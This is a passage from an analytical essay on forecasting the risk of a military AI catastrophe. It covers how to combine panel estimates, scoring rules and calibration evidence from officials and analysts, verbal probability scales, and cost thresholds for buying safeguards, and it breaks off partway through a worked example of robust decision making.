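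Some organisers correct for this by pushing the combined answer further from 50%, which is called extremising. Here that would be a mistake, because it would push 2% towards zero when the evidence supports a higher probability. The answer should move away from the panellists' shared starting point of 1%. To judge how far, the organiser also needs to know how much of their evidence is separate, because 2% is already right if both have only read the same newspaper.

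The tree adds a complication, because its branches have to fit together. Suppose that three panellists give control, limited competition and racing these probabilities:

- 10%, 30% and 60%
- 20%, 60% and 20%
- 50%, 40% and 10%

The medians are 20%, 40% and 20%, which add up to only 80%. The means are 27%, 43% and 30%, and means always add up to 100% if each panellist's own numbers do.

Combining each branch separately can also produce an estimate that no panellist holds. One panellist might put the chance of a race at 80% and the chance of catastrophe in a race at 1%, so her risk from racing is 0.8%. Another might put both chances at 20%, for a risk of 4%. The mean of their risks is 2.4%. But if the organiser averages the inputs first, she gets a 50% chance of a race and a 10.5% chance of catastrophe in one. Multiplying these gives about 5.3%, which is higher than either panellist's estimate.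 Each panellist should therefore work through the whole tree with her own numbers, and the organiser should combine only the totals.

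## Testing whether the probabilities are calibrated

Once a question has resolved, anyone can compare the forecast with what happened. The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single forecast it is

(f − x)²

where f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 90% to something that happened scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it didn't happen, she scores 0.81. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

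If the true chance of the event is p, a forecast of f scores on average

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second is zero only when f equals p, so she gets her best average score by stating the probability she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper.

Here are 40 invented forecasts about military AI, all for events due within a year.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Average Brier score |
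| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.17 |
| 30% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.17 |

The average over all 40 is 0.21. This forecaster is overconfident, because in every row the observed frequency is closer to 50% than her forecast was. Her score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination = 0.01 + 0.25 − 0.05

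Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events were. Half of them happened, so it is 0.5 × 0.5. Discrimination measures how well she distinguished the events that happened from those that didn't. It is the average squared gap between the observed frequency in each row and the overall frequency of 50%.

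Perfect calibration would have improved her score only from 0.21 to 0.20. A colleague who answered 50% to all 40 questions would have been perfectly calibrated but scored a worse 0.25, because those forecasts would not have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

Forty forecasts are also too few to rule out bad luck. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 26% chance of seeing eight or fewer of her ten 90% forecasts come true. A researcher would need about 85 forecasts made at 90% to have an 80% chance of detecting that such forecasts really come true only 80% of the time.

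### When the event is rare

Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1%. A forecaster who says 5% will score, on average, only (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 points worse than one who says 1%. Over 30 independent questions of this kind, the forecaster who says 5% has a 26% chance of getting the better score, because a single disaster is enough to put her ahead. A forecast of a military AI catastrophe by the end of 2040 provides only one question to score.

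Watching year by year hardly helps. If the hazard rate is 1% a year, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. If it is 0.1%, the chance is 99.0%. Ten quiet years therefore favour the lower rate by a factor of only 1.09, and someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would end up at 52% for the lower one. The number of quiet years needed to favour it by a factor of ten is

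ln 10 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 254

The 81 years without nuclear use are about twice as likely if the annual probability is 0.1% as if it is 1%. A disaster would be much stronger evidence than a quiet year, because a disaster in the first year is ten times as likely at the higher rate.

In the illustrative tree, whose inputs are all invented, raising the hazard under arms racing from 0.4% to 4% a year increased the total risk over ten years from 2.2% to 15.5%. A defence ministry might respond very differently to those two totals. Yet a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the lower total, because that outcome is just 1.16 times as likely under the lower total as under the higher one (97.8% / 84.5%).

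The choice of scoring rule matters more for rare events. The logarithmic score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. The table compares two bad forecasts of an event with a true chance of 1%.

| Forecast | Average loss, Brier | Average loss, logarithmic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (five times too high) | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 0.01% (a hundred times too low) | 0.0001 | 0.036 |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who nearly dismisses a disaster does better than one who worries somewhat too much. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) notes that analysts whose only mistake was missing the Third World War shouldn't expect public acclaim. For this reason, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) recommends the logarithmic score for cataclysms. That score gives forecasters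 a better incentive, but it provides no more evidence about whether their probabilities are calibrated. After ten years without a catastrophe, the total logarithmic scores of forecasters who said 0.1% and 1% each year would differ by only 0.09, which means the record would favor the lower forecast by a factor of about 1.09.

### Officials who are too sure

We can't check a panel's forecasts against the catastrophe itself, so the next best evidence is how well people in security jobs do on questions with known answers. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They were students at four defence colleges, and at most of these over 90% of a class took part. Each student estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for instance that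 NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

Statements the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. Moving every answer closer to 50% would have improved the scores of 96% of the officials.

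In one experiment, Friedman gave a randomly chosen group of officials a short text explaining how overconfident earlier classes had been, which took two minutes to read on average. That group scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the officials who didn't read it (lower is better), and nearly all of the gain came from more cautious answers. That is a large improvement for so little reading, and anyone running a military AI panel should copy the idea. But the officials who read the text still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time, and because each official took only one survey, the experiment couldn't measure how long the effect lasts.

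In a second experiment, half of the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the two average estimates added up to 110% instead of 100%, so people can overestimate the possibility a question names even when there are only two.

Most of the statements were about present facts, and the officials answered quickly. The data include only 2,546 forecasts. The officials were even more overconfident in those, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

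### Analysts who are not sure enough

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found the opposite bias in the Canadian government. They studied 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal versions of the reports, and two outside experts later determined what had happened.

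The average Brier score was 0.074, which is calibration error (0.016) plus uncertainty (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182). When the analysts called something likely, it was usually even more likely than they said.

| | Officials in Friedman's surveys | Canadian analysts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Mostly present facts, in a quick survey | Forecasts in reports, 96% of them for less than a year ahead |
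| Source of the questions | The researcher | Judgements in the analysts' own reports |
| Review | None | Consultation with colleagues, then a manager's approval |
| Average Brier score | 0.280 | 0.074 |
| Score for giving every statement the same sensible probability | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Typical error | Too certain | Not certain enough |

Differences in difficulty and accountability could explain the contrast. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Tetlock and Mellers point out that more than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which means that the analysts were almost certain and right. They compare this to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, which is easier than in St Louis. They also think that accountability helped, because Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, whereas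 officials answering a survey did not.

Mandel and Barnes also prefer accountability as an explanation. The analysts were more underconfident on harder and more important questions, as one would expect from people who are careful about what they sign. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up covering 2,013 forecasts made in words, again reports good calibration with some underconfidence, and finds no support for the idea that calibration was good mainly because the topics were easy. Both explanations could be partly right. Neither study randomly assigned some people to have their forecasts reviewed, so the data can't show how much the review contributed.

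Mandel and Barnes left about 20% of the Canadian forecasts with numbers out of the main score because their outcomes were ambiguous, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event clearly enough. When they included these forecasts with partial marks, the average score rose only to 0.090. Ambiguity would affect the score much more in a set of long-range forecasts about military AI, where a larger share might be impossible to judge.

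The two studies call for opposite corrections. Mandel and Barnes could improve the analysts' calibration by changing each 75% to 90%. Events the officials rated 80% likely happened only 55% of the time, so a similar figure from one of them should be lowered. A reader who finds a 75% forecast in a study of military AI can't tell which correction to make without the forecaster's track record. Such records are scarce because, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), most intelligence organisations don't track their own accuracy.

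Applying either correction to estimates of catastrophe would be an even worse mistake. Friedman advises officials who think something unlikely to treat its chance as closer to 40% than to 10%. That is sensible for statements like those in his surveys, but it would make a 1% estimate of the chance of nuclear war absurdly high. An overconfident estimate of a rare event should move towards the event's base rate, and the base rate for a military AI catastrophe is disputed.

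### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

A forecast made in 2026 about 2040 looks 14 years ahead, far beyond anything in the Canadian data. Tetlock and colleagues scored a small set of forecasts that look that far ahead. In 1988, 13 people judged how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list and also judged whether borders would change in 40 places. They spent about a minute on each country.

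| Average Brier score | Same base rate for every case | Non-specialists | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base rates in the first column were calculated with hindsight, so beating them was quite an achievement. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average probability of 72% when a country did acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% when it didn't. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. In the forecasts about borders, specialist knowledge made no measurable difference.

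This is evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it is thin. Only three countries changed their nuclear status (India and Pakistan in 1998, North Korea in 2006), so the specialists' lead depends heavily on their having identified those three. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, although the same few countries appear repeatedly. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they describe the period as placid.

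A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case in which a country went nuclear within 25 years than to one in which it didn't. For pairs of cases picked at random, specialists did so about 97% of the time, and generalists 89%. According to the article, most of the questions may have been easy.

Whether forecasting military AI is more like forecasting nuclear weapons programmes or border changes depends on the question. A nuclear weapons programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants, and in 1997 one forecaster could already name South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about. Forecasts of which armies will buy a known type of drone may have a similar basis. Forecasting whether a crisis in the Taiwan Strait will spread is probably more like forecasting border changes, which often follow wars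 and sudden political breaks.

The 1997 group also forecast the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, where a score can depend heavily on a single event. Specialists gave 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No nuclear weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with 0.85 against the others' 0.73.

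Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody will ever know whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years was 28%, so peace would have required only moderate luck. The specialists' better score also can't guide forecasts of the more distant future, because the two groups' forecasts were so close. Specialists gave 29% over 50 years and 40% over 100 years, while the others gave 30% and 42%.

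### The tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. Several of these were about AI, and on those both groups of forecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

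| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results favour the experts, but all of them depended on how quickly language models improved, so the superforecasters may have made a single mistake that counted against them four times. Dividing the probabilities row by row and multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this treats the rows as independent tests. If the four rows together provide only as much evidence as one typical row, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

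Both groups, however, overestimated progress in green technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Adjusting every technology forecast toward faster progress would therefore have made some of them worse.

Individual forecasters didn't beat two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change method and none that it beat the trend method. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. A study of military AI should still include the no-change forecast for comparison. If the researchers can't explain why their panel should do better, readers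 have little reason to prefer the panel's forecasts.

Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of any of the long-range risks by 2100. Short-range skill may still be relevant, because a score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of it. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Over 38 independent questions, the second still gets the better score more than one time in five. Such noise could easily hide a modest link between skill and risk estimates. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

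### Why military AI is harder still

Armies keep their best systems secret. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, notes that even a precise long-range forecast may be impossible to check if the information needed is secret or unreliable. For military AI, even budget figures would be uncertain. The sample criteria for arms racing require spending to grow by 25% a year. If an institute can estimate China's spending each year only to within 10%, true growth of 25% could appear as anything from 2% to 53%, and a referee could miss a real arms race or record one that isn't happening.

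Secrecy can also give the wrong forecasters the best scores. Suppose a question asks whether an army's AI will cause a serious false alarm by 2030, and armies admit to only one such alarm in four. If the true chance is 40%, the question will resolve "yes" only 10% of the time. Over many such questions, a forecaster who says 10% will score best and seem the most reliable judge of the danger.

The terms may also change meaning before 2040. Ten years from now, software that officers today call AI may count as ordinary software, and a treaty may define autonomy in a way no forecaster had in mind. Tetlock and colleagues checked whether a similar ambiguity affected their scores. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but didn't declare itself a nuclear power until 1998, so they also calculated the scores as if India had counted as a nuclear power from the start. The five-year scores didn't change.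 Referees for military AI could likewise score every forecast under two or three reasonable definitions and report whether the ranking of the forecasters changes.

Many military AI questions also share causes. If Washington and Beijing fall out, forecasts about talks, chip exports, incident reports and drone budgets could all fail in the same month. When every pair of n questions has the same correlation ρ, they are worth about

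n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is 50 / 10.8, or fewer than five. A forecaster with an excellent record on 50 questions about one rivalry may have made only a few good calls.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose a panel gives a 30% chance of a serious accident with an AI warning system, and the government responds by ordering a second, independent check. If there is no accident, the panel may have been wrong or it may have prevented one. To get around this, the panel can be asked in advance for two conditional probabilities, say 30% without the check and 5% with it. Referees can then score the forecast whose condition was met. But once the government orders the check, they can't score the 30% forecast that persuaded it to act.

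A forecast can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. A widely read estimate that China will probably race to build military AI may lead Congress to fund an American programme, and China may respond by racing. The forecast would then score well partly because people believed it.

Finally, a catastrophe may destroy the records or kill the people who would have scored the forecasts. Suppose, for illustration, that the true chance of catastrophe is 2% and that half of all catastrophes would end the scoring. Forecasts would then be scored in 99% of possible futures, made up of the 98% with no catastrophe and the 1% with a catastrophe that leaves scoring possible. A forecaster who correctly believes the chance is 2% would get the best expected score by saying about 1%. The scoring rule is still proper for every question that gets scored, but scoring is least likely after the worst outcomes.

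### Short-range questions as a substitute

Asking forecasters about events that will happen sooner could make calibration easier to test. But *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cautions that forecasting tournaments fit existential risk badly, because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

| Question for the next two years | What it is meant to inform | Main weakness |
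| --- | --- | --- |
| Will the government experts in Geneva recommend a legally binding instrument? | Cooperative control | The instrument could leave out the United States, China and Russia |
| Will American spending on autonomous weapons grow by at least 25% after inflation? | Arms racing | It shows one side, and only its public budget |
| Will either government confirm that it has used the US–China AI incident channel? | Whether an accident would spread | Silence may mean no incident or no disclosure |
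| Will operators in a published exercise correctly overrule an AI system's false warning? | The hazard in a crisis | Armies choose which exercises to publish |

Such questions have two uses, and they work better for one than for the other. The first is to find out who forecasts well. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, specialists had no lead on borders over short periods, and accuracy fell faster with time there than on nuclear status. This suggests a good short-range record on a subject is some evidence of how well someone will make longer forecasts on the same subject. A record on AI benchmarks or hydrogen prices should count for much less. For military AI, the test questions should therefore be about armies and diplomats. There should be at least a few hundred, spread over several rivalries so that one bad summit doesn't decide the ranking.

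Their second use is to show which path the world is on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that budgets would pass the 25% mark with a probability of 60% under arms racing and 30% under either of the other two paths. If they do, the probability of racing rises from the tree's 45% to

(0.45 × 0.6) / (0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.3) = 62%

If they don't, it falls to 32%. This is a substantial change for a single question, and the forecaster gets it within two years.

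The effect on the catastrophe estimate is much smaller. If racing has a probability of 62% and the other two paths are reduced in proportion, the total risk over ten years rises from 2.2% to 2.7%. The biggest uncertainty in the tree is the hazard *under* racing, which budget figures don't measure. The question about exercises is more relevant to that hazard because it tests a step on the way to a mistaken launch. Researchers could learn a good deal about the early steps in the fault tree by asking many similar questions, such as how long operators take to explain an alarm or how often two warning systems make the same mistake. But no short-range question can show how often a leader would complete the last step by believing the alarm and deciding to launch.

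One useful check compares a forecaster's probabilities over different periods, so it doesn't require outcomes. If the risk of an event is constant from year to year, someone who gives it 10% over five years should give it 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues compared their forecasters' answers with this rule. Most of those who gave 10% or more for the shortest period gave too little for the longer ones, and the nuclear specialists, who also had the better scores, came closest to the rule. A panellist may have good reasons to depart from it, such as a treaty she expects in 2030, and an organiser can ask for them when she submits her forecasts.

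## Whether to publish the numbers, and how to use them

Nobody can test the probability of a catastrophe against enough outcomes to know whether it is accurate, so some people think researchers shouldn't publish one. The argument reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a widely read post. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then learned that leading AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

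Digi24, a Romanian news site drawing on an article in *The Independent*, attributes to an Anthropic researcher the estimate that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity, but gives no date or method. It reports that Yasir Atalan, a data scientist at CSIS, called the figure a red herring with no credible analysis behind it. Atalan is right that a government can do little with a number in that form. But he also says that the worst consequences come when uncontrolled models become a significant part of command and control, and that officers in his team's research made different decisions when a model recommended escalation. A government that wanted to act on this would still have to ask how much such uses of AI raise the probability of catastrophe.

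### Scenarios without odds

The oil company Shell began writing scenarios for its managers around 1970, and its planners usually left probabilities out. Peter Schwartz, who led the scenario team in the 1980s, defends leaving them out in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). He warns that once scenarios have probabilities, managers are tempted to take only the most likely one seriously.

In the illustrative tree, whose inputs are all invented, arms racing is the most likely path at 45%, but the other two paths together have a 55% chance. A ministry that prepared only for a race would therefore probably be preparing for the wrong future. If a scenario is meant to make leaders think through a future they would rather ignore, telling them at the start that it has a 20% chance may give them an excuse to stop.

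Leaders who read three stories without odds still have to divide a budget among them, and they will do it using private guesses that their colleagues cannot see or correct. A reasonable compromise is to let leaders work through the stories first and give them the probabilities afterwards. Those probabilities should describe broad paths rather than individual stories, because each detail that makes a story more vivid also makes that exact story less likely.

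### Whether a government may act on a guess

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more serious objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology. They accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they argue that a state must justify its restrictions to the people it restricts, and that a panel's estimate of 3% isn't a justification unless the panel can explain it. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, which would burden companies and users to prevent a speculative harm.

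They see only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. The forecaster can point to similar past cases, but there are none for human extinction through AI. She can use a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can estimate how big an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. Or she can point to her own record, but a good record on elections is little evidence that she can forecast extinction, and even a long record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

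To show this, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good, except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Telling which is better by the logarithmic score would take about 100 million questions if the two answered separate sets. If both answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 would be enough, but no tournament will ever be that large either.

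They also think published estimates are probably too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and because the logarithmic score encourages unsure forecasters to err on the high side. The second reason is weaker than it looks, since a forecaster who is unsure whether the risk is 0.1% or 5% gets her best expected score by giving the average of her beliefs, which is also the number people should use when making a decision.

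Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against estimates of extinction and applies only partly to military AI. Forecasters of military AI can draw on past cases, such as weapons treaties, disputes between rivals and false nuclear alarms. These cases are poor matches, but they rule out some estimates. Of the forecast's inputs, the objection applies most to the hazard under arms racing, because neither history nor theory helps much in estimating it. Narayanan and Kapoor are much more favorable to forecasts of nearer events, and they say military spending on AI is worth forecasting. The sample criteria for arms racing measure that spending.

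Some critics doubt that a one-off event can have a probability at all. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, reply that people can report how strongly they believe that, for example, Greece will leave the eurozone, and that policy rests on such beliefs anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this but object to the quality of the estimates, so a better reply to them addresses what follows if the estimates are bad. Aryeh Englander made such a reply in a comment on their essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. He pointed out that if nobody knows the risk well enough to justify restricting AI development, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to make things worse.

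Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a good rule for laws about what citizens may publish, but it works less well for armies. A general who wants to put AI into a nuclear warning system would expose everyone else to a risk, so it is just as fair to ask the general for a numerical estimate of that risk.

### What vague words cost

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. Their report to President Kennedy said "a fair chance". The officer who wrote it expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable and approved the invasion.

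Jeffrey Friedman argues in *War and Chance* (2019) that analysts who avoid numbers still judge probabilities but express them less clearly. A common objection is that the numbers mean nothing. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except greater conviction. If conviction is the only difference, rounding forecasts should not make them less accurate, and that can be tested.

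Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics in a tournament funded by American intelligence. They scored the forecasts, moved each one to the middle of the band that a vaguer expression would cover, and scored them again. "We judge that" implies only that something is more likely than not, so it leaves two bands, with middles at 25% and 75%. Low, moderate and high confidence make three. (The figures come from a preprint of an article published in 2018.)

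| Average rise in the Brier score after rounding | American scale, seven unequal bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.8% | 3% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 6% | 40% | 236% | 562% |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 2% | 12% | 31% |

Rounding removed information from every group's forecasts, and the most from those of the superforecasters, the most accurate group. Their median loss with two bands was 142%, though their percentages are large partly because they had so little error to begin with.

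The table shows that "we judge that" loses much more accuracy than a well-defined scale of seven phrases, which reduced the typical forecaster's accuracy by under 1%. The real loss from using the scale is probably somewhat larger, because nobody in the tournament used words and the test assumes that every reader takes a phrase to mean the middle of its band. Kennedy certainly didn't read it that way.

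The low end of the probability scale matters most in a study of catastrophe. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped most with very rare events, but the preprint shows this clearly only for superforecasters. When Friedman and colleagues changed every forecast below about 14% to 7%, the superforecasters' scores got 86% worse on average. Across all forecasters, the average score got 3% worse, but the median got slightly better and the logarithmic score improved. Apparently many people had written 0% or 1% without being able to tell those cases from ones that deserved 7%. Specialists with no forecasting record may be no better at this, so the test gives only weak support for treating a panel's 1% and 3% as different findings. The forecasts were also made only 76 days ahead on average.

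People who had an hour of training in probability or worked in teams could use more probability bands meaningfully. Degrees and mathematical fluency made no measurable difference.

Another worry is that numbers unduly sway the people who read them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky action than those who received words, and more willing to gather further information. But when participants made the estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident. It is therefore probably safest to have a trained panel produce the numbers and officials read them.

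### The American and British scales

American and British intelligence services tie standard phrases to percentages. The American scale comes from a 2015 directive, and the British one is called the probability yardstick.

| American phrase | Range | British phrase | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
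| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% and above |

The American bands touch, while the British ones have gaps between them. A British analyst who puts the chance of something at 22% has no phrase for it and must move her estimate up or down. An American who reads "unlikely" in a British report may think of 40%, which a British analyst would call a "realistic possibility". Allies who share reports on military AI should print the percentage next to the phrase.

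Neither scale is much use for describing the risk of catastrophe, because almost every estimate in dispute falls in the bottom band. The illustrative tree gives a probability of 2.2% over ten years, and "remote" covers both that and 5%. The British scale also uses "remote" for one in a million, and the American scale has no phrase for anything below 1%.

Both services also report how confident they are in an estimate, which is different from the probability itself. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads with high confidence. An analyst might also give an arms race a 50% chance, but with low confidence, meaning she has little evidence and expects to change her mind. Readers often confuse the two. An American assessment of January 2017 on Russian interference in the presidential election printed a scale of probability phrases, but its main findings used confidence levels instead.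 The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Russia wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence", but the assessment didn't state how likely each agency thought it was.

### When the number changes the decision

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would halve the loss from a catastrophe that costs 100 units. The unit could be a billion dollars or anything else, provided it is the same for both. If the catastrophe has probability p, the safeguard saves 50 × p on average, so it pays when

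50 × p > 1, or p > 2%

More generally, a safeguard that costs C and removes a share r of a loss L is worth its cost when the probability p of that loss is above C / (r × L). A ministry that accepts the other figures but turns down the safeguard in the example is acting as if the risk were below 2%, even if no one has written down a probability.

This can be tried on a real disagreement from the nuclear survey by Williams and colleagues, in which three groups gave median estimates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The table assumes that all three groups are judging a risk that the safeguard would address.

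| Cost of a safeguard that halves the loss | It pays above | Superforecasters (1%) | Experts (5%) | Public (10%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 units | 0.2% | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 1 unit | 2% | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |
| 3 units | 6% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |
| 10 units | 20% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

For policies in the first and last rows of the table, a tenfold disagreement about the risk doesn't change the decision. The first row might include reviews of how operators handle false alarms, and the last might include scrapping a whole class of weapons, at least for someone who thinks the weapons prevent wars. Officials should work out which row a policy belongs in before they pay anyone to refine the risk estimate.

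A safeguard can also have benefits that don't depend on a catastrophe. If an independent check on an AI warning system costs 1 unit but saves 0.6 in ordinary maintenance and cancelled alerts, its net cost is 0.4. It is then worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.8%, so even the superforecasters would buy it. If the ordinary savings reached 1 unit, it would be worth buying however small the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like this, which help on balance even if the risk is negligible. Englander asks whether such policies would also be enough if the risk is high.

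Wrongly going without the safeguard also leads to a larger loss than wrongly buying it. In the illustrative tree, the total risk was 0.6% or 15.5%, depending on the hazard under arms racing. Buying the safeguard wastes 0.7 units if the risk is 0.6%, while going without it loses 6.8 units if the risk is 15.5%. Someone unsure which figure is right should therefore buy the safeguard if she gives the higher one more than about a 9% chance.

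That sum uses the mean, which some forecasters distrust. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates puts the best estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but calls means misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. The full distribution is more informative, but the decision to buy a safeguard can still depend on the mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The mean is 2.45%, so the safeguard is worth buying today, although the risk is very probably far below the threshold.

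The distribution becomes useful when the ministry can wait before buying the safeguard. On average, buying at once gains about 0.2 units, while finding out the true risk first and buying only if it is 20% gains 0.9. A study that established the true risk would therefore be worth up to 0.7 units, which is most of the safeguard's price. If everyone had agreed on 2.45%, the study would be worth nothing.

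The calculation stops being useful if the loss has no limit. Some people count every human life that might ever exist as part of the loss from extinction. The threshold then falls to practically zero, and the calculation justifies any safeguard, including ones that contradict each other. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. A study mostly avoids the problem if it defines catastrophe as a million deaths or compares safeguards under a fixed budget.

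### Plans that do well across many probabilities

Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on how the world works. RAND researchers have worked on it for decades. Michael Vermeer, a scientist there, writes in Scientific American (2025) that he and his colleagues doubted that extinction percentages help policymakers. They started from the hypothesis that AI poses no extinction threat and tried to disprove it.

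RAND's best-known method is robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to test a plan against thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the combinations in which the plan fails, work out what those have in common, and change the plan to cope. They wait until the end to ask how likely the remaining failures are. This often narrows a vague dispute about the future to one about a single condition.

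In this small example, each entry below is a plan's cost plus the average loss that remains. A plan's regret is how much worse it does than the best plan for the same risk. The drastic limit is an invented third option that costs 6 units and removes 90% of the loss.

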